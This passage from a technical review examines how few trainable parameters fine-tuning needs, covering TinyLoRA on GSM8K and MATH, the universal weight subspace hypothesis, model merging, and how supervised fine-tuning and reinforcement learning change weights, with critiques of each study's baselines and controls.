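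The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. But roughly 68% of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes gets about 68%. Training the 207 numbers would have to produce only about half of the improvement that full training does.

The trends in intrinsic dimension are probably more informative than the number for any one task. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, even though pretraining included none of the six tasks. Across published models of different kinds, larger ones also tended to need fewer numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task for someone who already has the pretrained model. On this view, 200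 numbers can describe MRPC because RoBERTa already contains most of what the task requires.

### TinyLoRA

In February 2026, Morris and colleagues took this much further with TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA that can train as little as one number. It starts from the SVD of a weight matrix W and keeps only the r strongest pieces, with their output patterns in U, their strengths in Σ and their input patterns in V. The new matrix is

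W' = W + UΣ(c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + …)Vᵀ

Each R is a fixed random r by r matrix, and training adjusts only the c's. If every c is zero, the model is unchanged. For example, with diag(3, 1), r = 1 and a single R whose only entry is 0.5, setting c to 0.2 strengthens the leading piece by 10% and gives diag(3.3, 1). Morris and colleagues use r = 2 in their main experiments, which lets the adapter also mix the two leading pieces.

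Several matrices can share the same c's. A model with 28 layers and seven adapted matrices in each has 196 free numbers if every matrix gets its own, but only one if all the matrices share it. Changing that one number still changes all 196 matrices, so an update with very few free numbers can act throughout the network.

Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training as many with SFT reached only 83%, and SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the update up to about 2 MB, or a million 16-bit numbers.

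They also trained on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. On tests such as MATH-500 and the AIME and AMC competitions, they recovered 90% of the improvement from full training while training only a thousandth as many numbers.

### Two baselines

In the results for MATH, the untrained model's GSM8K score is 88.2% instead of 76%. The untrained model's scores there exactly match those that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. Morris and colleagues most likely copied these scores from the earlier paper but measured the 76% themselves. If so, part of the apparent gain from training on MATH comes from comparing two different models tested in different ways.

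The starting score of 76% is also low for this model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released, so training thirteen numbers brought the model to about the score its developers had already measured. Much of the 15-point gain could come from adapting to this test's prompt, answer format or length limit.

Results are similar for a smaller Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights. *BoostLoRA* (2026) reports that it scores 76% before training, 81% with a 16-number TinyLoRA adapter and 87.0% after full fine-tuning. Qwen's developers report 86.7% for the instruction-tuned version. BoostLoRA's own method trains a series of tiny adapters, each on problems the model still gets wrong, and reaches 89.1%, which is higher than full fine-tuning.

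### Do the leading directions matter?

TinyLoRA acts on the principal weight directions, but its success doesn't necessarily show that reasoning is stored there. Morris and colleagues varied how many of these directions the adapter uses. Going from one to two helped a little, but using more made the results worse. They suggest that a larger frozen part makes the few trainable numbers harder to optimize.

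This comparison always includes the strongest directions, so it cannot show whether weaker or random ones would have worked as well. In the toy problem, random directions were enough, and the same may be true here. The comparison also doesn't show where reinforcement learning changes the weights when it can change all of them, which a later section covers.

### Why rewards need fewer numbers than examples

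Morris and colleagues explain the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT by how much information each gives the model. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example answer, including wording that has no bearing on correctness. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward based only on whether its own answer is correct, which is at most one bit of information. Details unrelated to correctness appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel out. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a similar argument from earlier work on LoRA.

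The argument explains why reinforcement learning could need a smaller update, but not why 26 bytes would be enough. If a model is right 76% of the time, checking whether an answer is correct supplies about 0.8 bits. The 26 bytes are thirteen 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits, so checking about 260 answers would supply enough information to fill them. A run with 100,000 answers supplies nearly 400 times as much. The task and the pretrained model must be part of the reason such a small update is enough.

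A 208-bit update is also too small to memorize many answers. It has only 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, so a standard counting argument limits how much worse the model can do on new problems than on its n training problems. With 95% confidence, the gap in accuracy is at most

√((208 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, this limit is about 10 percentage points. If the update could change all seven billion weights, the same formula would give a limit far above 100%, which would rule nothing out. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive limits of this general kind.

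The formula assumes that the pretrained model did not depend on the training problems, which would be false if its pretraining data included them. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. Qwen's developers filtered out a training text if it and a test item had at least 13 tokens in common, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and these tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. This filter could still miss a thoroughly reworded problem.

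Llama 3, another family of open models, responded much less to tiny updates. With fewer than five trainable numbers it hardly improved on GSM8K, and it needed about 500 to reach 85%. Overall, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many numbers as Llama models for the same performance. Qwen's exposure to similar problems could explain this, but so could other differences in pretraining or architecture.

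### Searching without gradients

With only a few numbers to set, one can search for good values without computing gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, do this with Bayesian optimization. They try one setting of the TinyLoRA numbers, run the model on 256 training problems and count how many it solves. A statistical model then uses all the results so far to choose the next setting. They compare this method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that Morris and colleagues also used, and give both methods the same random matrices.

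The table shows the gains on MATH-500 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

| Trainable numbers | GRPO | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

The search used about 30% of the training compute. Its advantage was clearest with two numbers, where GRPO missed good settings in the same two-dimensional space. A failed training run in a small subspace is therefore weak evidence that the subspace contains no solution. Measurements of intrinsic dimension call for the same caution, because they depend on the optimizer as well as the task. With eight numbers, the search no longer beat GRPO on this model and benchmark, and with 64 or 256 it tended to do worse.

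Training more numbers still helped considerably. GRPO gained 16.9 points with 256 numbers and 28.5 points with the 81 million in an ordinary LoRA adapter. Four numbers trained with GRPO gave about a quarter of LoRA's improvement. For the Instruct version, which had already been through reinforcement learning, even LoRA gained only 2.9 points.

Other model families improved little. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points when GRPO trained up to four numbers, and the gradient-free search did about as well. The small gains are therefore probably not just due to GRPO failing to find the right setting.

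### Three directions at a time

These language models all knew some mathematics already, so a small network trained from scratch gives a cleaner test of whether a model can learn something new under a tight restriction. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026), the task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. Networks often memorize the training examples first and only much later start to get new ones right. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

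Xu restricted the gradient for the network's 131,072 attention weights and counted the training steps until accuracy on new examples reached 98%. The "leading" directions in the table are the top three singular directions of recent gradients, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Gradient used for the attention weights | Steps to 98% |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3,358 |
| Only the three leading directions | 1,525 |
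| Only three random directions | 1,425 |
| All but the three leading directions | 3,300 |
| All but three random directions | 3,358 |

Keeping only three directions made grokking more than twice as fast, whether the directions were leading or random. Removing the three leading directions did no harm, so the network does not need them to learn, even though Xu found earlier in the paper that small movements along such directions change its internal features far more than random movements do.

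This does not mean that three dimensions are enough to learn the task. Xu drew new random directions at every step, so over 1,425 steps they could span more than 4,000 dimensions. The optimizer also rescaled the gradient after the restriction, and the restriction did not apply to weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. The network's other weights trained as usual.

Three random directions keep only about 0.002% of the gradient's energy on average, so the attention weights got very little guidance from the loss. Perhaps the other weights learned the task faster because the attention weights had stopped interfering. Freezing the attention weights would test this, but none of the five conditions does so. Xu attributes the speed-up to the number of directions rather than to which ones were used, but three was the only number tried.

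Keeping the subspace fixed seems to slow training. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) confines networks that solve differential equations to a single random subspace throughout training. Ten dimensions are enough to reach the same loss as ordinary training, but the networks take longer.

### Switched on or learned?

TinyLoRA training may only have gotten the model to use an ability it already had to solve the problems, or it may have taught the model something new. The small number of trainable parameters alone doesn't settle this, since Li and colleagues' networks started from random weights and learned to recognize digits with only a few hundred.

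Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style needs to change, for example towards longer answers, which often improve accuracy in mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) also targets style, using TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot holds objects it can already carry.

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, larger Qwen models needed fewer free numbers to get within 5% of full fine-tuning, as one would expect if they had already learned more. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for supervised fine-tuning. Training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, recovered much of the available reasoning performance in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse.

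*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the switching-on view to reinforcement learning in general, arguing that it mostly selects among reasoning steps the base model can already produce. In four pairs of models, a LoRA adapter reproduced the accuracy of the version trained with reinforcement learning. But the adapters were 0.27% to 0.49% of the size of the models, which would be 19 to 34 million numbers for a model with seven billion weights. That is plenty for learning something new.

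Zeng and colleagues' results are harder to explain if training only switches on skills a model already has. They trained all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B with reinforcement learning and measured how often at least one of k sampled answers was correct. If training only made existing good answers more likely, the untrained model should catch up as it gets more attempts. But it stayed 13 to 30 percentage points behind with up to 128 attempts per problem. The trained model also began to check its work and backtrack in about half its answers, which it had almost never done before. These habits could still have been present before training, but too rare for 128 attempts to reveal.

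Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, showed these habits from the start, and reinforcement learning hardly changed how often they appeared. This may be why tiny adapters work so well on Qwen models. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, training all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights raised its GSM8K score from 39.7% to 79.2%. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, training four numbers or fewer hardly changed the model's performance. The setups differ, but the gap between the two results is very large.

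The better explanation for the 13-number result on Qwen is therefore that training switched on an ability the model already had, though full reinforcement learning probably also teaches some models something new. The 13 numbers change how billions of frozen weights respond. They do not contain the ability to do arithmetic, and they would do nothing useful in another model. Forbidding the direction that one successful adapter used would not necessarily keep the ability switched off, because other directions might also switch it on. In the toy problem, one could forbid ten random directions and still find a solution among the other 990.

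## Comparing the weights of many trained models

If different skills use the same few directions, models trained for different tasks should differ mainly along those directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for this pattern in more than 1,200 trained models, most of them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They propose the broadest form of the sharing claim, that networks with the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, whatever their task, data or starting weights.

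### What the models would share

Their method, which they revised in October 2026, is a higher-order SVD, an extension of the SVD to arrays with more than two indices. It treats each layer separately:

1. Stack the layer's weight matrices from all the models into one array, indexed by model, output and input.
2. Subtract the mean of each feature.
3. For each mode (one way of indexing the array), unfold the array into an ordinary matrix and take its SVD.
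4. Keep the top k directions of each mode.
5. Rebuild each model by projecting its weights onto those directions and adding the mean back.

With a single mode, this is the same as PCA. For each layer, the models then share either a set of input patterns, which span the row space of the layer's matrices, or a set of output patterns, which span the column space. Each model has its own coefficients, which give the amount of each pattern in its weights.

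For example, leaving the mean aside, suppose every row of every model's matrix is a multiple of (1, 2). One pattern then describes every row in the collection. A model with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has coefficients 1 and 2, while a model with rows (−3, −6) and (0, 0) has coefficients −3 and 0. The two models share exactly the same subspace but compute very different functions.

### Five hundred adapters

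The largest language-model test uses 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different written task. Every adapter has rank 16, so each of its two factors has 16 vectors per adapted matrix, which makes 8,000 vectors per factor and matrix across all 500 adapters. Kaushik and colleagues ran PCA on these vectors and found most of the variance in 16 or fewer directions in every layer.

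This is far more overlap than chance would produce. The input-side vectors have 4,096 entries. If the adapters pointed in unrelated random directions, the top 16 directions of the pooled vectors would account for only about 1% of the variance, or about 6% if each adapter relied on just one of its vectors.

But the adapters could overlap for reasons unrelated to skills. One of LoRA's two factors usually starts at random values. If all 500 training runs used the same random seed, every adapter started with the same 16 vectors in that factor, so they shared a 16-dimensional subspace before any training. The factors are also not unique, as Kaushik and colleagues point out. Doubling a vector in one factor and halving its partner in the other leaves the adapter's effect unchanged but quadruples the first vector's contribution to the variance. Running the analysis on the product of the two factors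 would avoid this problem.

A better test is whether the subspace fits adapters that were not used to find it. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine unseen tasks, using subspaces from increasingly large collections of adapters. They report Rouge-L scores, which measure how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order.

| Adapters used to find the subspace | Score on nine unseen tasks |
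|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, not rebuilt | 73.7 |

With 450 adapters, the subspace preserved nearly all of the performance on tasks that weren't used to build it. This is probably the paper's best evidence for sharing. A common random start can't explain the rise from 55.8 to 72.3, because 50 adapters would reveal a common start about as well as 450.

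The same rise makes it less plausible that 16 fixed directions serve every task, because fifty adapters supply 800 vectors, which should be more than enough to identify those directions if all the tasks shared them. The comparison also lacks a score for Mistral with no adapter, so it is unclear how much of the 55.8 comes from the adapters.

### The leftover components

As a control, Kaushik and colleagues removed the top k directions and rebuilt the adapters from the strongest of those that remained, which they call the secondary subspace. Performance fell sharply.

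The leftover directions are perpendicular to the shared ones and, by construction, hold less variance. An adapter rebuilt from them therefore makes a smaller change to the base model, which would usually have less effect. Rescaling the adapters rebuilt from the shared and leftover directions to the same size would remove this difference.

The control also does not isolate the effect of sharing directions across models. The strongest components of a single adapter's own SVD would probably work better than the rest, even with no other model involved. A test of sharing would compare directions taken from other tasks' adapters with an equal number of random directions, at the same update size.

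### Fine-tunes of one base model

Kaushik and colleagues also analyzed full sets of weights, including those of about 500 vision transformers (ViTs), which apply the transformer architecture to images. They projected all layers except the first and last onto a 16-dimensional subspace. For a handful of models from the collection, accuracy averaged 94.1% after projection, compared with 94.4% before. For models they had kept out of the collection, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%, or about 40% more mistakes.

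The most serious objection is that the 500 ViTs are fine-tunes of the same base model, so their similarity is hardly surprising. A commenter called modeless raised it in the Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025). When mlpro asked why models trained on very different data would be similar, modeless answered that nearly all of their training was identical, down to the order of the data, with a little fine-tuning on top.

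The collections themselves support this objection. The paper lists its ViTs as fine-tuned models, and some of their names suggest repeated runs with different learning rates or dropout settings. More than 100 of the 177 GPT-2 models come from a single Hugging Face account. The 50 LLaMA-3-8B models are also fine-tunes.

A collection of nearly identical models can look low-rank even if fine-tuning changed each one in a completely different way. If n models have the same matrix W, the singular directions of their pooled rows are the eigenvectors of nWᵀW. WᵀW has the same eigenvectors, with the same share of the total along each, so the variance plot for 500 copies is identical to the plot for one model. Subtracting an average row, as in the adapter analysis, does not change this, because it removes the same row from every copy.

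Subtracting the base model's weights would leave only what fine-tuning changed. LoRA adapters already contain only that change, so they are better evidence than the ViTs. But fine-tunes of the same model could still overlap without sharing a skill, because their activations are similar, as in Ruscio and Thompson's shuffling experiment.

The paper's theorem assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution, that each model learns its own task accurately, and that the kth eigenvalue is larger than the next one. Under these assumptions, the top-k subspace estimated from T tasks approaches the true one, with a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish that a low-rank shared subspace exists.

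A top-k subspace exists even if the tasks have almost nothing in common. What matters is how much it leaves out. Its average squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues,

λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …

and nothing in the theorem forces this sum to be small. If 1,000 eigenvalues are nearly equal, the top 16 directions can be well defined and still miss about 98% of the variation. The theorem is also about the functions that models compute. It carries over to their weights only under further assumptions, such as a simplified model whose output is linear in the weights.

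### Networks trained from scratch

Overlap between networks with no common ancestor would be much stronger evidence, but such networks are harder to compare. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its behavior unchanged but reorders the columns of the next layer's weight matrix. Two networks could therefore learn the same thing and still seem to use different directions.

Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment, which used nine ResNet-50s (convolutional image classifiers) trained from scratch on datasets that include faces, house numbers and medical scans. In these networks, a small grid of weights called a kernel connects each input channel to each output channel. They treated each kernel as a separate vector. A 3×3 kernel becomes a vector of nine numbers, one for each position in the grid, and reordering the channels does not mix up those positions.

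The leading kernel patterns were computed from all the models except the one being rebuilt. The table shows average accuracy on five datasets, with no further training.

| Variance kept | Accuracy of rebuilt networks |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% |
| Original networks | 81.00% |

At the 80% setting, each rebuilt ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million coefficients for its 1.26 million or so 3×3 kernels, an average of 1.7 per kernel. Choosing 1.7 of the nine directions at random would keep only 19% of the variance. So independently trained networks favor some of the same small patterns.

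This sharing is much narrower than the name "universal subspace" suggests. Neighboring pixels in images tend to be similar, so many image networks may learn smooth 3×3 patterns whatever they are trained to recognize. Each network has its own coefficients, which determine how strongly each channel affects every other. Of the 52 layers analyzed, 36 have 1×1 kernels. These layers hold about half of the network's convolutional weights, but a 1×1 kernel is a single number, so it has no pattern to share.

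Kaushik and colleagues consider the ResNet result a lower bound because they think nine models are too few to estimate the subspace well. That explanation seems doubtful, since the vectors have only nine entries and one layer of one network supplies thousands of kernels. Including the target network in the collection raised accuracy only from 77.91% to 78.26% at the 80% setting.

Another test applied the same kernel method to 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, some trained from scratch and a few fine-tuned. Rebuilding generators that had been left out of the collection barely changed their Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, which went from 3.208 to 3.204. The individual images changed more, with a similarity to the originals of about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10% of the full brightness range.

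A test on whole weight matrices used 20 networks trained from scratch, each generating one 3D shape. The collection included the network being rebuilt, so the test doesn't show whether the subspace fits a new model. Even so, rebuilding the networks raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models.

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data would use similar subspaces. The main condition is that training selects the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most. It is not known whether ordinary networks meet this condition. If they do, the overlap would come from the data and not necessarily from shared skills.

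### A fair null comparison

Comparing against a random subspace shows only whether the overlap exceeds chance. A proper null comparison would remove the skill but keep the base model, inputs and training recipe the same.

For fine-tunes, one could subtract the base weights, find the leading directions from all the updates but one, and measure how much of the held-out update they capture. One could then repeat the measurement on an update from training with shuffled labels. Suppose the directions capture 60% of the held-out update. If they also capture 55% of the shuffled-label update, nearly all the overlap comes from the common setup, but if they capture only 5%, shared skills are a much better explanation.

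The concern is realistic because Belrose and Scherlis found similar bulks for real and shuffled labels. Comparing two fine-tunes on the same task with different random seeds would provide a ceiling. For networks trained from scratch, one would first have to match their hidden units.

Another control randomly rotates each update, which preserves its singular values but removes any agreement between updates. If the pooled updates still look low-rank, the low rank comes from the individual updates and not from directions they share.

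All of these comparisons would need a separate version for reinforcement learning, which may change weights in a different pattern from SFT.

### Variance and ability

Even if the models do share a subspace, it could account for most of the variance in their weights but little of what they can do. Suppose 500 fine-tunes differ in two weights. The first has a standard deviation of about 3 because some runs trained for longer and moved further towards the same answer format. The second has a standard deviation of about 1 and determines which task the model can do. The first weight accounts for 90% of the variance, but discarding the differences in the second would erase every task-specific skill.

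The share of variance kept can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the ResNet table, reducing it from 95% to 80% lowers accuracy by about three percentage points, but reducing it from 80% to 60% lowers accuracy by another 21. The losses can also differ greatly between tasks. In a test with five ResNet-50s, some fine-tuned and some trained from scratch, the rebuilt networks lost 3.3 points on average but 9.7 on photographs of pets.

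High accuracy after rebuilding can be misleading too, because much of a fine-tuned model's ability comes from its base model. The more relevant measure is the recovered gain, the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that survives rebuilding. The rebuilt ViTs scored 87.8% on unseen tasks, against 91.3% for the originals. If the base model would have scored 80% with each fine-tuned model's own final layer, the subspace recovered 7.8 of the 11.3 points gained, or 69%, but if the base model would have scored 87.8%, the subspace recovered none of the gain.

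Kaushik and colleagues also used shared directions to train models for new tasks. They took four directions per layer from four or five existing ViTs, froze those directions, and trained only 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all weights | Accuracy, 10,000 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Food-101 | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 98.82% | 90.1% |
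| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Pets | 91.2% | 89.4% |

Accuracy falls by less than three points on four of the five datasets, but on Flowers the error rate rises from 1.2% to 9.9%. Perhaps the four or five source models supplied few directions useful for telling flowers apart, or training needed more than eight passes through the data.

The results are good for so few trainable numbers, but random directions might have done as well, since Aghajanyan and colleagues needed only a few of them for RoBERTa-Large. Kaushik and colleagues' own test on RoBERTa-base gave an average score of 84.0 on six language tasks, compared with 83.7 for LoRA. Neither experiment includes a random subspace of the same size, so the results support the sufficiency claim more than the sharing claim. Only deletion tests can show whether the models need these directions.

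### Merging independent fine-tunes

Model merging is a more practical test of sharing. It combines several fine-tunes of the same base model into one set of weights without further training. If the fine-tunes' updates share useful changes, adding the updates together should strengthen those changes.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tried this with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each one they collected 12 public fine-tunes, made for various purposes, and tested merged versions on 16 benchmarks of general ability. The simplest method, Task Arithmetic, adds the changes from the fine-tunes to the base weights W₀:

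W = W₀ + λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₙ)

The other methods modify the changes to reduce conflicts or to preserve particular directions. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from the base model's 55.3% after merging all 12 fine-tunes.

| Method | How it combines the updates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | Adds them | +1.02 |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | Adds them, then strengthens the weakest directions | +1.07 |
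| TIES-Merging | Drops small changes and those with a minority sign | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | Moves part of the way towards their average | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | Keeps each update's leading directions and makes them perpendicular across models | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | Adds them, then makes all directions equally strong | −5.36 |

Individual fine-tunes scored 1.11 points below their base model on average, and only a quarter beat it. But in these tests, merging six or more with Task Arithmetic always gave a small improvement over the base model. Merging all 12 also beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models. This would make sense if each update contained a small useful change that others shared, along with harmful changes that differed between models.

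But if a few shared directions carried most of what the fine-tunes had learned, one might expect a larger gain, and might expect TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which work with leading directions, to do best. They did worst, though this is not decisive because they also moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did, and Hitit and colleagues found that large moves went with lower accuracy. A fair test of the directions would use updates of equal size. The benchmarks also measured general ability, not the specialized skills that each fine-tune might have gained.

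Kaushik and colleagues report much better results in their own merging comparison, which used eight LoRA fine-tunes of a ViT. Their method retained 83.5% of the individual models' accuracy on average, while the best of six competing methods retained 68.0%. However, their method keeps separate coefficients for each task, never averages or combines them, and uses the right set at test time, while the competing methods use a single set of weights for all eight tasks. The experiment therefore shows how well a shared basis can compress the models rather than how well their skills combine.

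A model could lose much of its accuracy in the shared basis, even with its own coefficients. The basis retained 98.5% of the accuracy on scene photographs but only 61.3% on traffic signs. The scene result does little to distinguish the method from its competitors, which all retained more than 93% on the same task.

Models can share a subspace and still merge poorly, because their coefficients in it can have opposite signs. If two models have updates of (3, 1) and (−3, 1), storing only the first coordinate of each preserves most of both updates, but adding the updates gives (0, 2) because the first coordinates cancel. This overlap would also make the shared directions hard to protect. Blocking all changes to the first coordinate would prevent the second task from undoing the first, but it would also block 90% of the update the second task needs, measured by squared length.

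## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change weights

If reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning without changing its principal weight directions, the improvement does not require changing them. Those directions may still matter, because the improved model can still use them unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the natural comparison because engineers use it on the same models and similar problems.

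The main evidence comes from *The Path Not Taken*, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2025. In the models they examined, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the stored weights exactly as they were, while SFT left only 0.6% to 18.8%. They explain the difference in three steps:

1. Each RLVR step makes only a small change to the policy, meaning the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.
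2. The pretrained weights steer this small change away from the principal weight directions and towards directions of low curvature.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so many weights look untouched.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and for a small weight change Δ it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. If the KL divergence for one training step is at most K, and the curvature given by F is at least μ along every direction the step uses, the step's length is at most √(2K/μ). Recipes without an explicit KL penalty clip the update when a token's probability changes too much, which has a similar effect.

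The mathematics for the second step is less convincing. Zhu and colleagues use a theorem that limits how far an update can rotate a matrix's leading directions. The sine of the angle is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between the matrix's own singular values. For diag(3, 1) the gap is 2, so an update whose largest singular value is 0.1 can rotate the leading direction by at most about 3 degrees. But this limit applies to any small update, including one from SFT, so it explains why small updates preserve the principal directions but not why RLVR would avoid them.

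### Why so many weights look unchanged

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) show in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight's stored value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. At every step, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in their runs. A weight of 0.0005 can therefore change in one step, but a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction.

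In one set of experiments, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. Without that copy, rounding discards them permanently, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training then needs a higher learning rate.

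When Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. The sparsity mostly reflects the low learning rates used in RLVR, so RLVR may leave a weight unchanged even when changing it would help. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, RLVR became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives from a simplified model that SFT and RLVR work best at different rates, so comparing them at the same rate would also be unfair.

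The percentages also depend on the definition of "unchanged". Zhu and colleagues count any change in the stored value and find that 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a mathematics model trained with RLVR, were unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, ignore changes smaller than 0.00001 and get 77.4% for the same model. They also list an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RLVR model with only 47% unchanged, so sparsity does not reliably indicate how a model was trained.

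### Does RLVR avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues looked at individual weights and found that RLVR changed "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, less often than chance would predict. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Of the weights that RLVR visibly changed, 73% were among the smallest 30% in the model, compared with 32% for SFT.

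Rounding could produce much of this pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 rounds away small changes to large weights. When Zhu and colleagues left out the principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap with RLVR's changes dropped further, as we would expect from rounding alone.

Comparing the singular directions before and after training is less sensitive to rounding. In a representative layer of Shen and colleagues' model, SFT rotated the leading directions by more than 10 degrees and RLVR by less than half a degree. However, the SFT run started from the pretrained model and the RLVR run from the SFT model. The two updates also probably differed a lot in size, and a smaller update rotates the directions less, whatever its own direction. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined training sequences in which the reinforcement learning stage changed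 the weights by only 0.4% to 17% as much as the whole sequence did.

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, provides the missing control for singular values, a random update of the same size. A small update ΔW changes the ith singular value by about uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ. For an n × n matrix, only n of the update's n² coordinates have this form, so a random update has on average 1/n of its energy in them. The measured share was 1.02 to 1.35 times this baseline for RLVR, depending on the type of matrix, and 89 to 1,364 times for SFT.

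RLVR therefore preserves the singular values about as well as a random update would, with no sign that it specially avoids changing them. SFT is the unusual case, and this SFT run is an extreme one. It trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1.

The DeepSeek-R1 run is also the outlier in Qi and colleagues' experiments. They split the weight updates from various training stages into three parts. The first changes the strength of a matrix's existing pieces, the second recombines its input and output patterns, and the third lies outside those patterns. In 24 of the 25 stages that had improved the model, removing the first part lowered the model's mathematics score by at most 4.3 points, for both SFT and reinforcement learning. In the DeepSeek-R1 run, removing it lowered the score by 20.3 points, and the model got stuck in loops of self-correction,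 writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

Removing the first part usually removes very little of the update, which could explain why it does little harm. Qi and colleagues controlled for this in two training sequences where the part was large. In one, removing it lowered performance by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 for an equally large random part. In the other, the DeepSeek-R1 sequence, removing it did more harm than removing a random part. Overall, they found no clean geometric division between SFT and reinforcement learning, and one pair of runs with matched data and compute produced nearly identical updates.

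*ISO* also tests whether RLVR needs to change a model's singular values, which are the strengths of its existing components. It froze every singular value of Qwen3-4B-Base and let RLVR change only the singular vectors. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 15.6% to 47.0%, compared with 44.8% for the best ordinary AdamW run, so this improvement doesn't require changing the singular values. The experiment doesn't show that the leading directions can also stay fixed, because it left all the singular vectors free to rotate.

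An update can be low-rank and still avoid the principal weight directions. For example, adding 0.1 to the bottom-left entry of diag(3, 1) is a rank-one update that connects the first input to the second output and hardly changes either singular value. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* keeps only the leading direction of each matrix's RLVR update and rescales it to the full update's size. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model reasons about as well as the fully trained one. This supports the sufficiency claim for leading update directions, but not for principal weight directions.

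Shen and colleagues also compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model guides it token by token. When they confined the rest of training to 16 directions that had formed early, on-policy distillation maintained its performance, but SFT performed substantially worse.

### Forcing training onto principal directions

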